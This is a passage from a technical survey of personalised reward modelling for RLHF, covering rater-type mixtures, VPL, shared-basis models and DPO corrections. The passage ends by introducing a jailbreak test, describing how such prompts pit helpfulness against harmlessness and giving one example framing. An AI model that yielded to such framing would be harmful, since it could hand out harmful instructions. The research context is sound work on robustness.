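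Suppose the current model has two types, which happen to match low-income students (20%) and high-income students (80%). A response about the Pell Grant scores 2 points higher than the alternative for the first type and 1 point lower for the second. A low-income student therefore prefers it with probability $\sigma(2)$, or 88%, and a high-income student with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%. A rater labels three pairs. She prefers the grant response in two of them. The third pair is unrelated to money, and each type would make the same choice as her with probability 73%.

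| | Low-income type | High-income type |
|---|---|---|
| Share before any labels | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| First label (prefers the grant response) | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Second label (prefers the grant response) | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Third label (unrelated to money) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Product of the column | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Chance that she belongs to the type | 73% | 27% |

Two of her labels raised the estimated probability that she is a low-income student from 20% to 73%. The third had no effect because both types are equally likely to give it. If she had rejected the grant response in one of the two pairs, the probability would have been only 12%, so a single label can change which type she most likely belongs to. When the model refits the reward functions, her labels get a weight of 0.73 for the low-income function and 0.27 for the high-income one. Some versions instead assign each rater entirely to her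 most likely type.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, describe choosing the number of types as a trade-off between bias and variance. Adding types lets people who want different things have separate reward functions, but leaves less data to fit each one. Park, Liu and colleagues suggest grouping raters when each has supplied too few labels to train an individual reward model. The groups can also depend on the arbitrary starting point, so developers commonly run the procedure several times.

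The PAL method lets a rater fall between types. It learns a few prototype raters, represents each real rater as a weighted average of them, and scores a response by how close it lies to that rater's position. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested PAL on PRISM with about four labelled examples per rater. For raters in the training data, PAL predicted 70.8% of new choices correctly, against 64.0% for a single Bradley–Terry model. For raters outside the training data, it predicted 59.0% correctly, slightly worse than the single model's 61.0%, apparently because so few labels were not enough to place a new rater.

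### Mixtures that sort prompts

A related design divides up the prompts instead of the people. A mixture of reward experts has several small reward functions, called experts, and a router, a network that reads the prompt and decides how much weight each expert gets. With $\pi_k(x)$ for the weight of expert $k$ on prompt $x$, the loss for one label is

$$-\log\sum_{k}\pi_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(a)-r_k(b)\big).$$

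This resembles the mixture of types, but the sum now applies to each label separately, and the rater's identity does not appear.

In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) found that such models tend to make poor use of their experts. The router spread its weights almost evenly, and the experts' judgements were strongly correlated. Their sparse version adds three terms to the loss. One encourages the router to concentrate its weight on a few experts for each prompt, another encourages it to use all the experts across a batch of prompts, and the third penalises correlation between the experts' judgements.

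They tested it on forum questions from four categories (academic, professional, cooking and fiction) but did not give the model the category labels. Of the prompts on which an expert had the most weight, 84.8% came from that expert's main category, compared with 60.8% without the extra terms. Overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, mainly because the router often failed to give the most weight to the best expert.

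A developer can adapt the model to an individual rater by adjusting the router to fit her labels without changing the experts. With 50 labels, this raised accuracy by 25.8 points on a dataset of varied preferences, compared with 9.6 points for the version without the extra terms. The adjusted router represents her by a rule for weighting the experts, which can favor one expert for cooking and another for fiction. Fifty labels is a lot to ask of a rater, though, when the average PRISM participant took part in only about six conversations.

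### A vector inferred from a few labels

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the list of types with a vector $z$ for each rater, a short series of numbers with no meaning fixed in advance. Its method, variational preference learning (VPL), has two parts that are trained together.

VPL's encoder uses a rater's labels to estimate her position $z$. A language model first converts each response, together with its prompt, into a vector. For each pair the rater has labelled, a small network combines the vectors for the preferred and rejected responses. Another layer then merges the results from all her pairs and outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate of $z$. These define a normal distribution $q(z)$ over her plausible positions.

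The decoder is the reward model. It takes a response $a$ and a vector $z$ drawn from the distribution, and outputs a score $r(a,z)$. The same response can score high with one vector and low with another.

Training maximises, on average over raters and labels,

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim q}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(a,z)-r(b,z)\big)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

where $a$ is the response the rater preferred. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective, except that the score now depends on $z$, so it improves when $z$ carries useful information about the rater. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far her cloud departs from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, usually a bell curve around zero. Without this penalty, the encoder could give every rater a tiny, isolated point, and the decoder would never learn what to do with the positions in between, where a new rater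 might land.

VPL needs several labels from each rater but no other information about her. A developer can represent a new rater by running the encoder once on her labels, without retraining anything. Poddar and colleagues envisage asking each new user two to eight survey questions.

They tested VPL on two language datasets with simulated raters. In the first, called Pets, two raters agree on the best and worst of four animals but disagree about the middle two. The second uses UltraFeedback, a collection of responses with separate scores for several qualities. Each rater prefers whichever response scores higher on her favourite quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The figures are the percentages of choices each reward model predicted correctly.

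| Test | Single reward model | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Pets, pairs that divide the raters | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two types (GPT-2) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, two types (Llama 2) | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
| UltraFeedback, four types (GPT-2) | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

DPL does little better than a single reward model because it has no information about which side of a disagreement a particular rater is on. Much of VPL's lead comes from how the UltraFeedback test was built. Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all types agreed or were undecided, and when two equally common types disagree on every pair, no model without information about the rater can beat 50%. The simulated raters also followed their rules without error. The test therefore shows that a few labels can reveal a rater's type when the types are sharply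 different, but it does not measure how much real people would gain.

Poddar and colleagues also reversed some of the labels that the encoder received after training. With a quarter of them reversed, VPL still beat the other models. With half reversed, the labels carried no information about the rater, and VPL did no better than a single reward model. On the Pets data, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reversed every label, and the rater's position flipped sign. The encoder's only information about a rater is the answers she chooses to give, so a person who answered every question backwards would land on the opposite side of the space.

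Later work found two weaknesses in VPL. One is posterior collapse, in which the decoder learns to ignore $z$ and gives every rater almost the same scores. *Swap-guided Preference Learning* attributes this partly to noisy labels, which make $z$ unreliable early in training, and partly to the decoder's access to the full prompt and response, which are enough to predict most choices without $z$. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also reports collapses in two simulated robotics tasks, but in those the encoder began to output invalid numbers and training broke down.

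VPL's other weakness is that it makes little use of extra labels. Bose and colleagues observed that VPL's vectors barely changed as a new rater supplied more examples. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with simulated raters. VPL scored 78% after five answers from a new rater and 80% after both ten and twenty, while the paper's own method scored 77%, 83% and 85%.

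### Weights on shared reward functions

The method that overtook VPL in that test assumes that people care about roughly the same things in different proportions. A shared-basis model has a small set of common reward functions $V_1,\dots,V_K$, and each rater $i$ has a weight for each:

$$r_i(a)=w_i\cdot V(a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}V_k(a).$$

Bose and colleagues call their version LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), and Shenfeld and colleagues call theirs PReF (personalisation via reward factorisation). Film recommendation systems use the same idea when they predict a viewer's ratings from a few underlying tastes. Training fits the shared functions and everyone's weights together, so nobody has to name the functions in advance. It minimises the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, with each rater's own reward in place of the common one.

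To place a new rater, a developer keeps $V$ fixed and looks for the weights that best explain her labels:

$$w_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{w}\sum_{j}\log\Big(1+e^{-w\cdot(V(a_j)-V(b_j))}\Big).$$

This is logistic regression, a standard and fast calculation. It has only $K$ unknowns, so a handful of labels can be enough.

The two student types from the mixture example can serve as the shared functions, with weight $w$ on the low-income function and $1-w$ on the high-income function. The grant response leads by 2 on the first and trails by 1 on the second, so its overall lead for a rater is $2w-(1-w)=3w-1$. If she labels ten such pairs and prefers the grant response in seven, the best weight makes the predicted chance 70%, so $\sigma(3w-1)=0.7$ and $w=0.62$. The model describes her as someone between the two types who likes the grant advice moderately. A mixture model with the same functions and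 the earlier shares would instead give an 81% chance that she is a low-income student, and would predict that any such student prefers the grant response 88% of the time.

If she preferred the grant response in nine pairs out of ten, $w$ would reach its maximum of 1, because LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. However she labels the pairs, LoRe cannot give her a stronger preference for the grant than the strongest one among the shared functions. PReF allows any weights but penalizes large ones. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses LoRe without its restriction on weights so that one rater can have a negative weight on something that another values. Freedman's system likewise fits new raters' weights over fixed functions, then has the raters' reward models vote on an AI system's answers.

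The weights have no meaning apart from the functions they multiply. Doubling every function and halving every weight leaves all predictions unchanged, as does any other invertible mixing of the functions with a compensating change in the weights. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this freedom made training unstable. They stabilized it with the penalty on large weights and a starting point calculated from the table of raters' preferences. In their tests, using more than six shared functions added little benefit.

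PReF also chooses which questions to ask. After each answer, it estimates which weights are still plausible and generates a pair of responses for which those weights give the most different predictions. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. A rater's early answers therefore affect both the model's estimate of her weights and the questions she sees later.

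Shenfeld and colleagues tried the method on 28 volunteers. Each compared 30 pairs of responses, and the first 15 comparisons set the volunteer's weights. The last 15 each paired a GPT-4o response with a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted response 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This is one of the few tests in which real people judged the personalised output, although the shared functions came from simulated raters.

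Users' answers to comparisons were also a better basis for personalisation than their self-descriptions. PRISM's participants had written instructions for how a language model should behave. Responses that followed these instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses did so 76.7% of the time with five answers and 80.2% with ten. A language model judged the responses, so these figures are weaker evidence of real satisfaction than the volunteers' choices.

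Learning the shared functions in the first place requires data from many raters. PReF needs many raters to label the same pairs, but in PRISM each participant held her own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues used labels from language models playing the participants, about 50 per prompt. LoRe can learn from raters who never saw the same pair, but it still needs enough of them to separate the functions. Barreto and colleagues, cited by Freedman, derived bounds on how the error of such models depends on the number of raters and training examples.

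### Do the gains hold up?

Most evidence for each design comes from the people who proposed it, but two groups have run several of the methods on the same datasets, which allows a partial check. Bose and colleagues did this in 2025 when they introduced LoRe. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a smaller language model and added its own method, VRF. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly, averaged over raters in the training data and new raters. For PersonalLLM, it uses the setting with the most diverse raters.

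| Reward model | PersonalLLM, Bose and colleagues | PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues | PRISM, Bose and colleagues | PRISM, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry | 86.4 | 90.4 | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| VPL | 86.5 | 86.6 | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| PAL | 85.7 | 89.0 | 64.9 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 93.8 | 89.0 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| VRF | – | 95.3 | – | 61.8 |

LoRe's lead of more than eight points on PRISM disappeared in the second comparison. On Reddit post summaries that 40 real raters had labelled, LoRe still led the single model by one or two points. Bose and colleagues trained a thin layer on top of a strong existing reward model, while Lee and colleagues retrained all of a small language model. Either group may also have tuned its own method more carefully than its rivals', so neither set of results is conclusive. But the second comparison suggests that a good single reward model is harder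 to beat than the first results implied.

The high scores on PersonalLLM also warrant some caution. Its raters are simulated, and each one's preferences are a weighted sum of ten existing reward models. Shared-basis models assume exactly this form, but real people's preferences may not fit it.

VRF combines an encoder like VPL's with shared reward functions. The encoder uses a rater's labels to produce a distribution over her plausible positions. Each shared function has its own distribution, and it gets more weight the closer that distribution is to the rater's. If the weight is spread over functions that rank a pair differently, the model's prediction moves towards 50%, which makes it less overconfident about raters it has little information about. Its advantage over the single model on PRISM was still only 1.7 points.

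Ryan and colleagues tested the methods on conversations from PRISM and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous language models, choosing those that seemed to leave most room for personal taste. With a language model of 3 billion parameters, a single reward model was right 69.0% of the time on Chatbot Arena, compared with 60.6% for PAL and 56.7% for VPL. On PRISM, the single model was right 61.7% of the time, PAL 56.8% and VPL 58.3%. The single model had far more training data because it could use the full datasets, including people with too few labels for personalisation. However, a developer choosing between the methods could also train a single model on the full datasets.

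SynthesizeMe describes the rater in words. A language model guesses why she made each choice, and the method discards the guesses that fail to predict what she chose. The language model then uses the remaining guesses to write a short persona, such as a curious reader who values structured answers. Next, the method selects the past choices that best help predict her other choices. The persona and these examples go into the prompt of a language model that judges new responses.

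Giving a 70-billion-parameter judge both the persona and the examples raised its accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56.7% to 62.0%. The examples alone also gave 62.0%, while the persona alone lowered accuracy to 53.7%, so this gain came from the examples. Adding personas to a single reward model of the same size raised its accuracy from 71.5% to 72.2%, well within the margin of error.

A persona has the advantage that the rater and the developer can read it. Ryan and colleagues compared personas with what PRISM's participants had said they wanted from a language model. The largest model's personas matched the right person's statement 56% of the time and a random person's 46–47% of the time. Many of the personas were evidently general enough to suit almost anyone.

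Small differences in accuracy may also matter little for the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranked reward models by accuracy and by how well they worked for selecting or training a policy's responses. When accuracy was measured on a personalised version of PRISM, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.09 for picking the best of several responses and 0.14 for reinforcement learning. Identical rankings would give 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Accuracy on the paper's own benchmark gave higher but still weak correlations of 0.26 and 0.37.

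### When diversity among raters helps

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation, for shared-basis models, of why personalisation helps in some tests and not in others. In Kang's setting, a system repeatedly shows responses to raters, observes their choices and refits the shared functions and weights. The system's regret is the total reward that raters miss because the response it ranks highest is not their favourite.

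Kang proves that regret can stay bounded if the raters are diverse enough that their weight vectors together cover every direction in the space of shared functions that could change which response is best. Bounded regret means that serious mistakes eventually almost stop, and under this condition a simple method that always acts on its current best estimate achieves it. If the condition fails, every method in a broad class has regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The condition also helps when the labels have already been collected. The number of labels needed to bring the expected loss below $\varepsilon$ then grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each further tenfold reduction in loss requires about the same number of extra labels.

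Diversity among raters can reveal errors that would otherwise stay hidden. Suppose one shared function scores detail, another scores accuracy, and every rater gives each a weight of ½. If the model overrates a response by 1 on detail and underrates it by 1 on accuracy, the errors cancel for every rater, so no label can reveal them. If instead half the raters care only about detail and half only about accuracy, the model's overall score is off by 1 for each rater, and their choices soon reveal the error.

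Kang measures this with the matrix $G=\mathbb E[w_iw_i^{\top}]$, the average over raters of each weight vector times its transpose. For an error $g$ in the shared functions, $g^{\top}Gg$ is the average squared error in the raters' own rewards. In the example, $g=(1,-1)$, and the result is 0 for the like-minded raters and 1 for the divided ones. The error cancels out for raters who weigh both functions equally, so recruiting more of them would not reveal it. The model would still mispredict the rewards of a new rater who cares only about accuracy.

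Park and colleagues had earlier assumed a similar kind of diversity to prove that pooling data across raters reduces the number of labels needed. Kang shows that a version of this condition is necessary as well as sufficient for the best rates. Disagreement is a source of error in a single reward model, but here it provides the information needed to tell the shared functions apart.

The proof relies on assumptions that real data may not meet. It assumes that the number of raters is finite, that each rater's favourite response leads the next best by at least a fixed margin, and that every reward is exactly a weighted sum of the shared functions. It also assumes that raters choose according to their true rewards, with only random error, which excludes raters who choose answers to influence where the model places them.

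## What can comparisons reveal about disagreement among raters?

Even when every rater is honest, comparisons give only partial information about how raters differ. Some kinds of disagreement can't be detected from anonymous labels, however many the developer collects. Some of these can be detected if the developer knows which labels came from the same person, but a few can't even then.

### Different populations, identical labels

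Siththaranjan and colleagues use two responses to prove that comparisons cannot always reveal which response has the higher average value. Response $a$ is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, $b$ is worth 3 to half the raters and −1 to the other half, so its average value is 1. In a second population, $b$ is worth 1 to half the raters and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. If raters always choose the response they value more, half the labels favour $b$ in both populations. A training method given the same labels must return the same ranking, which will be wrong for one population.

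Random error in raters' choices can make these two populations distinguishable, but other populations then become indistinguishable. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, 61% of labels favour $b$ in the first population and 39% in the second, because raters make fewer errors when they care more. But suppose low-income students, a fifth of the total, choose the Pell Grant response 99% of the time, and high-income students choose it 30% of the time. Then 43.8% of labels favour it, and its average reward is 0.24 above the alternative's. If every student instead chose it 43.8% of the time, the labels would look the same, but its average reward would be 0.25 below the alternative's.

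Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, proved that with at least two responses and two rater types, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons how the responses rank by average reward. The result holds for Bradley–Terry and any other model in which the chance of choosing a response varies continuously with the difference in reward.

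One proof takes any population of raters, multiplies everyone's rewards by 100, and adds indifferent raters until the original ones make up 1% of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but 99% of raters now choose at random, so no response can win more than 50.5% of its comparisons with another. Larger multipliers bring the shares as close to 50% as one likes, so no fixed number of labels is enough.

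That argument depends on a few raters having enormous rewards. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much average utility is lost when every utility must lie between 0 and 1. Their raters choose $b$ over $a$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(b)-u(a)))$, where a higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If each rater supplies one comparison, then for any method there is some population where the best achievable average utility is at least about $\beta/2$ times what the method achieves. At $\beta=5$, where a rater picks a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 99.3% of the time, the exact factor is 2.5.

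When $\beta$ is large, the worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as this limit, and can be far worse when training must keep the policy close to the original model. Nash learning from human feedback, which chooses a probability distribution over responses that no single response beats on average, matches the limit. Collecting more comparisons from each rater doesn't allow either method to do better than the limit, because both still pool the labels.

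### What determines DPL's spread?

DPL also learns from anonymous labels, but it reports a spread for every response. This spread needs careful interpretation. Shirali and colleagues show that methods that minimise a sum of losses over individual anonymous labels, as DPL does, cannot in general recover how much the difference in reward between two responses varies across raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues themselves left open the conditions under which DPL recovers the true distribution of utilities.

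The formulas for DPL's loss show some of what can go wrong. The examples that follow are derivations from those formulas, not experimental results.

DPL draws the utilities of the two responses independently, although in a real comparison both utilities belong to the same rater. Suppose half the raters like detail and value two detailed responses at 3 and 2. The other half dislike detail and value the same responses at −2 and −3. Everyone values a short response at 0. All raters then prefer the first detailed response to the second, and each detailed response wins half its comparisons with the short one.

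If DPL gave both detailed responses wide, overlapping distributions, it would predict that the second sometimes beats the first, which never happens in the labels. The categorical version can match the labels exactly by giving the detailed responses fixed utilities near the middle of the scale and the short response an equal chance of the lowest and the highest utility. A developer looking for responses that raters disagree about would then find the short one, even though it is the only response that all the raters value equally.

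The size of the spread is also partly arbitrary. The mean-and-variance loss depends only on the gap between two means relative to their spreads, so doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves it unchanged. A standard deviation of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the model's other outputs. The arbitrary scale does not affect $r^2$, which is a ratio of variances.

The categorical version avoids this by using fixed utilities from 0 to 1, but its loss depends only on their order. For example, with three utility levels, response $x$ might always have the middle one, while $y$ has the lowest or the highest with equal probability. If the levels are 0, 0.5 and 1, both responses have a mean of 0.5 and $r^2$ is 0. Changing the middle level to 0.1 leaves the loss the same, but gives $y$ the higher mean and raises $r^2$ to 0.24. The developer's choice of evenly spaced levels therefore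 affects both the ranking by mean and the share of variation that the model attributes to hidden context.

In the extreme case, half the raters rank all the responses in the reverse order of the other half, so every comparison splits 50–50. The mean-and-variance model minimizes its average loss by making all the means equal, and the loss is then the same for any values of $\sigma$. As long as the model keeps some spread, $r^2$ is 0, which is correct in that the response alone explains none of the variation in the labels.

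The spread the model reports for any single response, however, is arbitrary. One group's top response is the other's bottom response, while a response exactly in the middle has the same rank for everyone, but the labels contain no information that distinguishes the two. The reported spread therefore depends on the network's starting weights and the details of training. In the categorical version, the small bonus for spread-out distributions would push the model towards equal probabilities on all ten utilities for every response, contested or not.

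In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) use nearly the same case to show that random error does not solve the problem. If half the raters have some reward function and the other half have its negative, the Bradley–Terry formula gives 50% for every pair across all raters, whatever the function is.

Chidambaram and colleagues' remedy is to ask each rater for her favourite of three responses. Suppose the rewards are 3, 0 and −3 for half the raters and −3, 0 and 3 for the rest. Raters still split evenly on every pair, but under the three-way version of the formula only 5% choose the middle response, compared with a third if everyone were indifferent. They use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that one such choice per rater can identify the whole distribution of tastes, even without rater IDs. The theorem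 requires unlimited raters, sufficiently varied responses, and rewards that are weighted sums of known features.

### A second label from the same rater

Another remedy is to link labels from the same person. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows what this adds for a single pair of responses. A 50–50 split can arise if everyone is unsure, if two groups firmly disagree, or if nobody has a preference but the form requires an answer.

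| What lies behind a 50–50 split | Two different raters disagree | One rater, asked twice, contradicts herself | Would decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Anonymous labels give only the first column of figures. Asking the same raters a question again identifies the firm camps, and letting them abstain distinguishes raters who waver from those who have no preference. More generally, the gap between the first two columns measures lasting disagreement and is proportional to the variance across raters in how often they choose a given response.

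The distinction matters because the developer might average out the noise, personalise the model or ask a better question, depending on the case. In simulations, a rule that relied on anonymous labels alone did little better than chance at choosing among these three. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater's two answers are independent once her type is known. A rater who remembers her first answer and repeats it would make momentary uncertainty look like a settled view. The method also estimates each pair separately, so many raters would have to judge the same pair twice.

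Shirali and colleagues use linked labels to improve direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that trains a policy directly on comparisons. DPO treats the reward of response $a$ as

$$\eta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy gives the response, $\pi_0(a)$ is the probability it had before this training, and $\eta$ is a constant. A response that has become more likely has a positive implied reward. DPO puts the difference between two implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

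When raters differ, this confuses two quantities. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which a rater's reward for $b$ exceeds her reward for $a$, and let $\bar\Delta$ be its average across raters. The share of labels that favour $b$ is the average of $\sigma(\Delta)$, but DPO treats it as $\sigma(\bar\Delta)$. The first-order correction adds the next term that matters in a Taylor expansion:

$$\mathbb E[\sigma(\Delta)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\operatorname{Var}(\Delta).$$

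In the population where $b$ leads by 3 for half the raters and trails by 1 for the others, $\bar\Delta$ is 1 and the variance is 4. The true share of labels favouring $b$ is 61%. Uncorrected DPO predicts 73% and the corrected formula predicts 55%, so the correction halves the error. The correction can also increase the error, because the expansion leaves out the skew in the population. If $b$ leads by 2 for a fifth of raters and trails by 1 for the rest, the true share is 39%, but the uncorrected formula gives 40% and the corrected one gives 44%.

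The correction needs the variance of rewards across raters, which can't be estimated from anonymous labels. Shirali and colleagues therefore train a second model on pairs of labels from the same rater to predict the chance that one person would give both answers. Given the same comparison twice, this model estimates the average of $\sigma(\Delta)^2$. Subtracting the square of the average choice probability leaves the variance of raters' choice probabilities, and dividing that by $\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2$ gives the approximate variance of rewards. The paired training labels can come from different prompts, so no rater has to answer the same question twice.

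They tested the correction in a small artificial environment with three equally common types. The policy with the best average reward favours responses near the ideals of the two outer types, but ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle. The corrected version favoured the outer responses, and strengthening the correction beyond what the formula prescribes brought the policy even closer to the best one.

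### Labels from every type

Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can be made consistent if a developer knows each rater's type and can have one rater of each type label every comparison. Consistent here means that, with enough data, DPO converges on the policy that is best for the average reward. Their loss uses only the comparisons where all the types gave the same answer.

This works because the Bradley–Terry formula uses exponentials of rewards. The chance that independent raters all choose $b$ is the product of their individual chances, and multiplying exponentials adds the rewards in their exponents. With $K$ equally common types, the chance that a unanimous verdict is for $b$ is exactly $\sigma(K\bar\Delta)$. In the example with differences of 3 and −1, both types choose $b$ in 25.6% of cases and both choose $a$ in 3.5%. Unanimous verdicts are therefore for $b$ 88% of the time. This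 equals $\sigma(2)$, and dividing 2 by the number of types gives the correct average difference of 1.

The method leaves the other 71% of comparisons unused. Unanimity becomes rarer with more types. If ten types were each equally likely to choose either of two responses, they would all agree only 0.2% of the time. The method also depends on raters making errors, since two types that always chose according to opposing preferences would never agree.

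Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, every consistent loss of this kind must ignore comparisons on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and responses only through the policy's probabilities and its starting probabilities. A consistent loss must give the right policy for every possible combination of the types' preferences, and using comparisons on which the types disagree would give the wrong policy for some combinations. A developer who trains the policy directly must therefore give up either consistency or most of the information about disagreement.

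Shirali and colleagues also tried the unanimous loss on a language model, Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types that preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, while one trained with the unanimous loss agreed on 93.9%. For policies trained directly, agreement rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. They built the training set by drawing new labels for each pair until all three types agreed. This kept every pair, but a developer using real raters would have to pay for all the discarded rounds of labels.

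Training a separate reward model for each type avoids the dilemma. Each model can learn from all of its own type's labels, including those that raters of other types would dispute. The developer then averages the models' scores, relabels the comparisons by that average and trains the policy on the new labels. This approach is consistent and makes full use of the data, provided the individual rewards can be learned, but each additional type requires training and storing another model.

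Learning individual rewards also takes repeated labels. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, studied how often a rater must repeat a comparison to rank options by average utility when nothing links one rater's preferences to another's. Averaging the usual estimates can require a number of repeats that grows with $1/g^2$, where $g$ is the smallest gap in average utility between two options. The usual estimate caps differences at the largest permitted value, and adding raters cannot remove the resulting bias. Better estimators need only about $\log(1/g)$ repeats, and no method can improve on that rate. Halving the gap then adds a fixed number of repeats instead of quadrupling them. Even a few repeats may be hard to get, since an early release of Chatbot Arena data had fewer than three votes per person.

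### The zero point and the scale of a rater's rewards

Even when we know who gave each label, comparisons leave two features of a rater's rewards undetermined. One is their zero point. Only differences between rewards affect a rater's choices, so a model can subtract a separate constant for each rater and prompt without changing any prediction, as Kang notes. Some models fix the zero point by convention. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), for example, sets each person's average score across all items to zero.

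The choice of constants changes which responses look contested. In the earlier example, raters who like detail value the two detailed responses at 3 and 2 and the short one at 0, while the others value them at −2, −3 and 0. If we subtract 2.5 from all of the first group's rewards and add 2.5 to all of the second group's, both groups value the detailed responses at 0.5 and −0.5, but the short response is worth −2.5 to the first group and 2.5 to the second. Every rater would still make the same choices, but all the disagreement has moved to the short response, as it did in DPL's fit. Comparisons can therefore show that raters disagree about how the short response compares with the detailed ones, but not which of the responses they disagree about. The ranking by average reward stays the same because the shifts change every response's average by the same amount. Shirali and colleagues prove that,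 in general, only rankings by weighted sums of raters' rewards are unaffected by such shifts.

The other undetermined feature is the scale. If a rater prefers $b$ to $a$ in $W$ of $d$ repeated comparisons, the basic estimate of the difference in her utilities is

$$\frac1\beta\log\frac{W}{d-W}.$$

Aiyer and Shao assume that $\beta$, the consistency of raters' choices, is known and the same for everyone. If a rater chooses $b$ nine times out of ten, the estimated difference between the options is 2.2 when $\beta$ is 1 but only 0.55 when $\beta$ is 4. The labels do not show which estimate is right, because a large difference that is hard to judge can produce the same choices as a small one that is easy to judge. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a study of random choice, finds that binary choices alone cannot uniquely identify how difficult a comparison is.

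This matters most when a developer averages rewards across people. Suppose two raters both value $b$ one unit more than $a$, but the first has a $\beta$ of 1 and the second, more careful rater has a $\beta$ of 3. The first chooses $b$ 73% of the time and the second 95%. A model that sets $\beta$ to 1 for both estimates a difference of 1 for the first rater and 3 for the second, so the careful rater gets three times the weight in the average, although she cares no more about the outcome. A rater who gave the same answer every time would appear to have an extremely strong preference, even if her preference were weak.

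## What does optimising the low end of the reward distribution achieve?

When a developer averages rewards, one group's gains can offset another group's losses. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed using DPL's output for risk-averse optimisation, which means selecting responses by the low end of their reward distribution instead of the mean. A response that pleases some people and appals others has a wide distribution, so its low end is poor even if its mean is high.

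### Three measures of the worst case

The simplest measure is a low quantile. If $U_a$ is a draw from the distribution that DPL predicts for response $a$, the $\alpha$-quantile is

$$Q_\alpha(a)=\min\{q: P(U_a\le q)\ge\alpha\}.$$

For a normal distribution and $\alpha=0.01$, this equals $\mu-2.33\sigma$. A response with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores −0.66, so it ranks above one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, which scores −1.33.

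A quantile ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. The average of the worst cases, known in finance as conditional value at risk, takes them into account. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, use the form

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(a)=\max_t\Big\{t-\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(t-U_a,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

The best threshold $t$ is the $\alpha$-quantile, and the result is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. At $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary mean.

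In the Pell Grant example, the grant response is worth 10 to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 to the rest. The worst half of its outcomes average −1, and the worst 90% average 0.22. A response worth 0 to everyone therefore scores higher when $\alpha$ is below 0.88. This is because the low end of the distribution comes from the students who like the grant response least, who are the high-income majority here.

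Maximin applies to rater types instead of single responses. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a policy $\pi$ to solve

$$\max_\pi\Big\{\min_k\,\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[r_k(a)]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\Big\},$$

where $r_k$ is the reward function of type $k$ and the last term keeps the policy close to the original model $\pi_0$. The size of a type has no effect on this objective, so a type with 1% of raters gets the same protection as one with 60%. The expectation covers all the policy's responses, which means that a type can do badly on one prompt if it does well on others. A quantile judges each response separately.

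### The jailbreak test

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the low quantile on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Many jailbreaks work by setting helpfulness against harmlessness. One prompt asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign.

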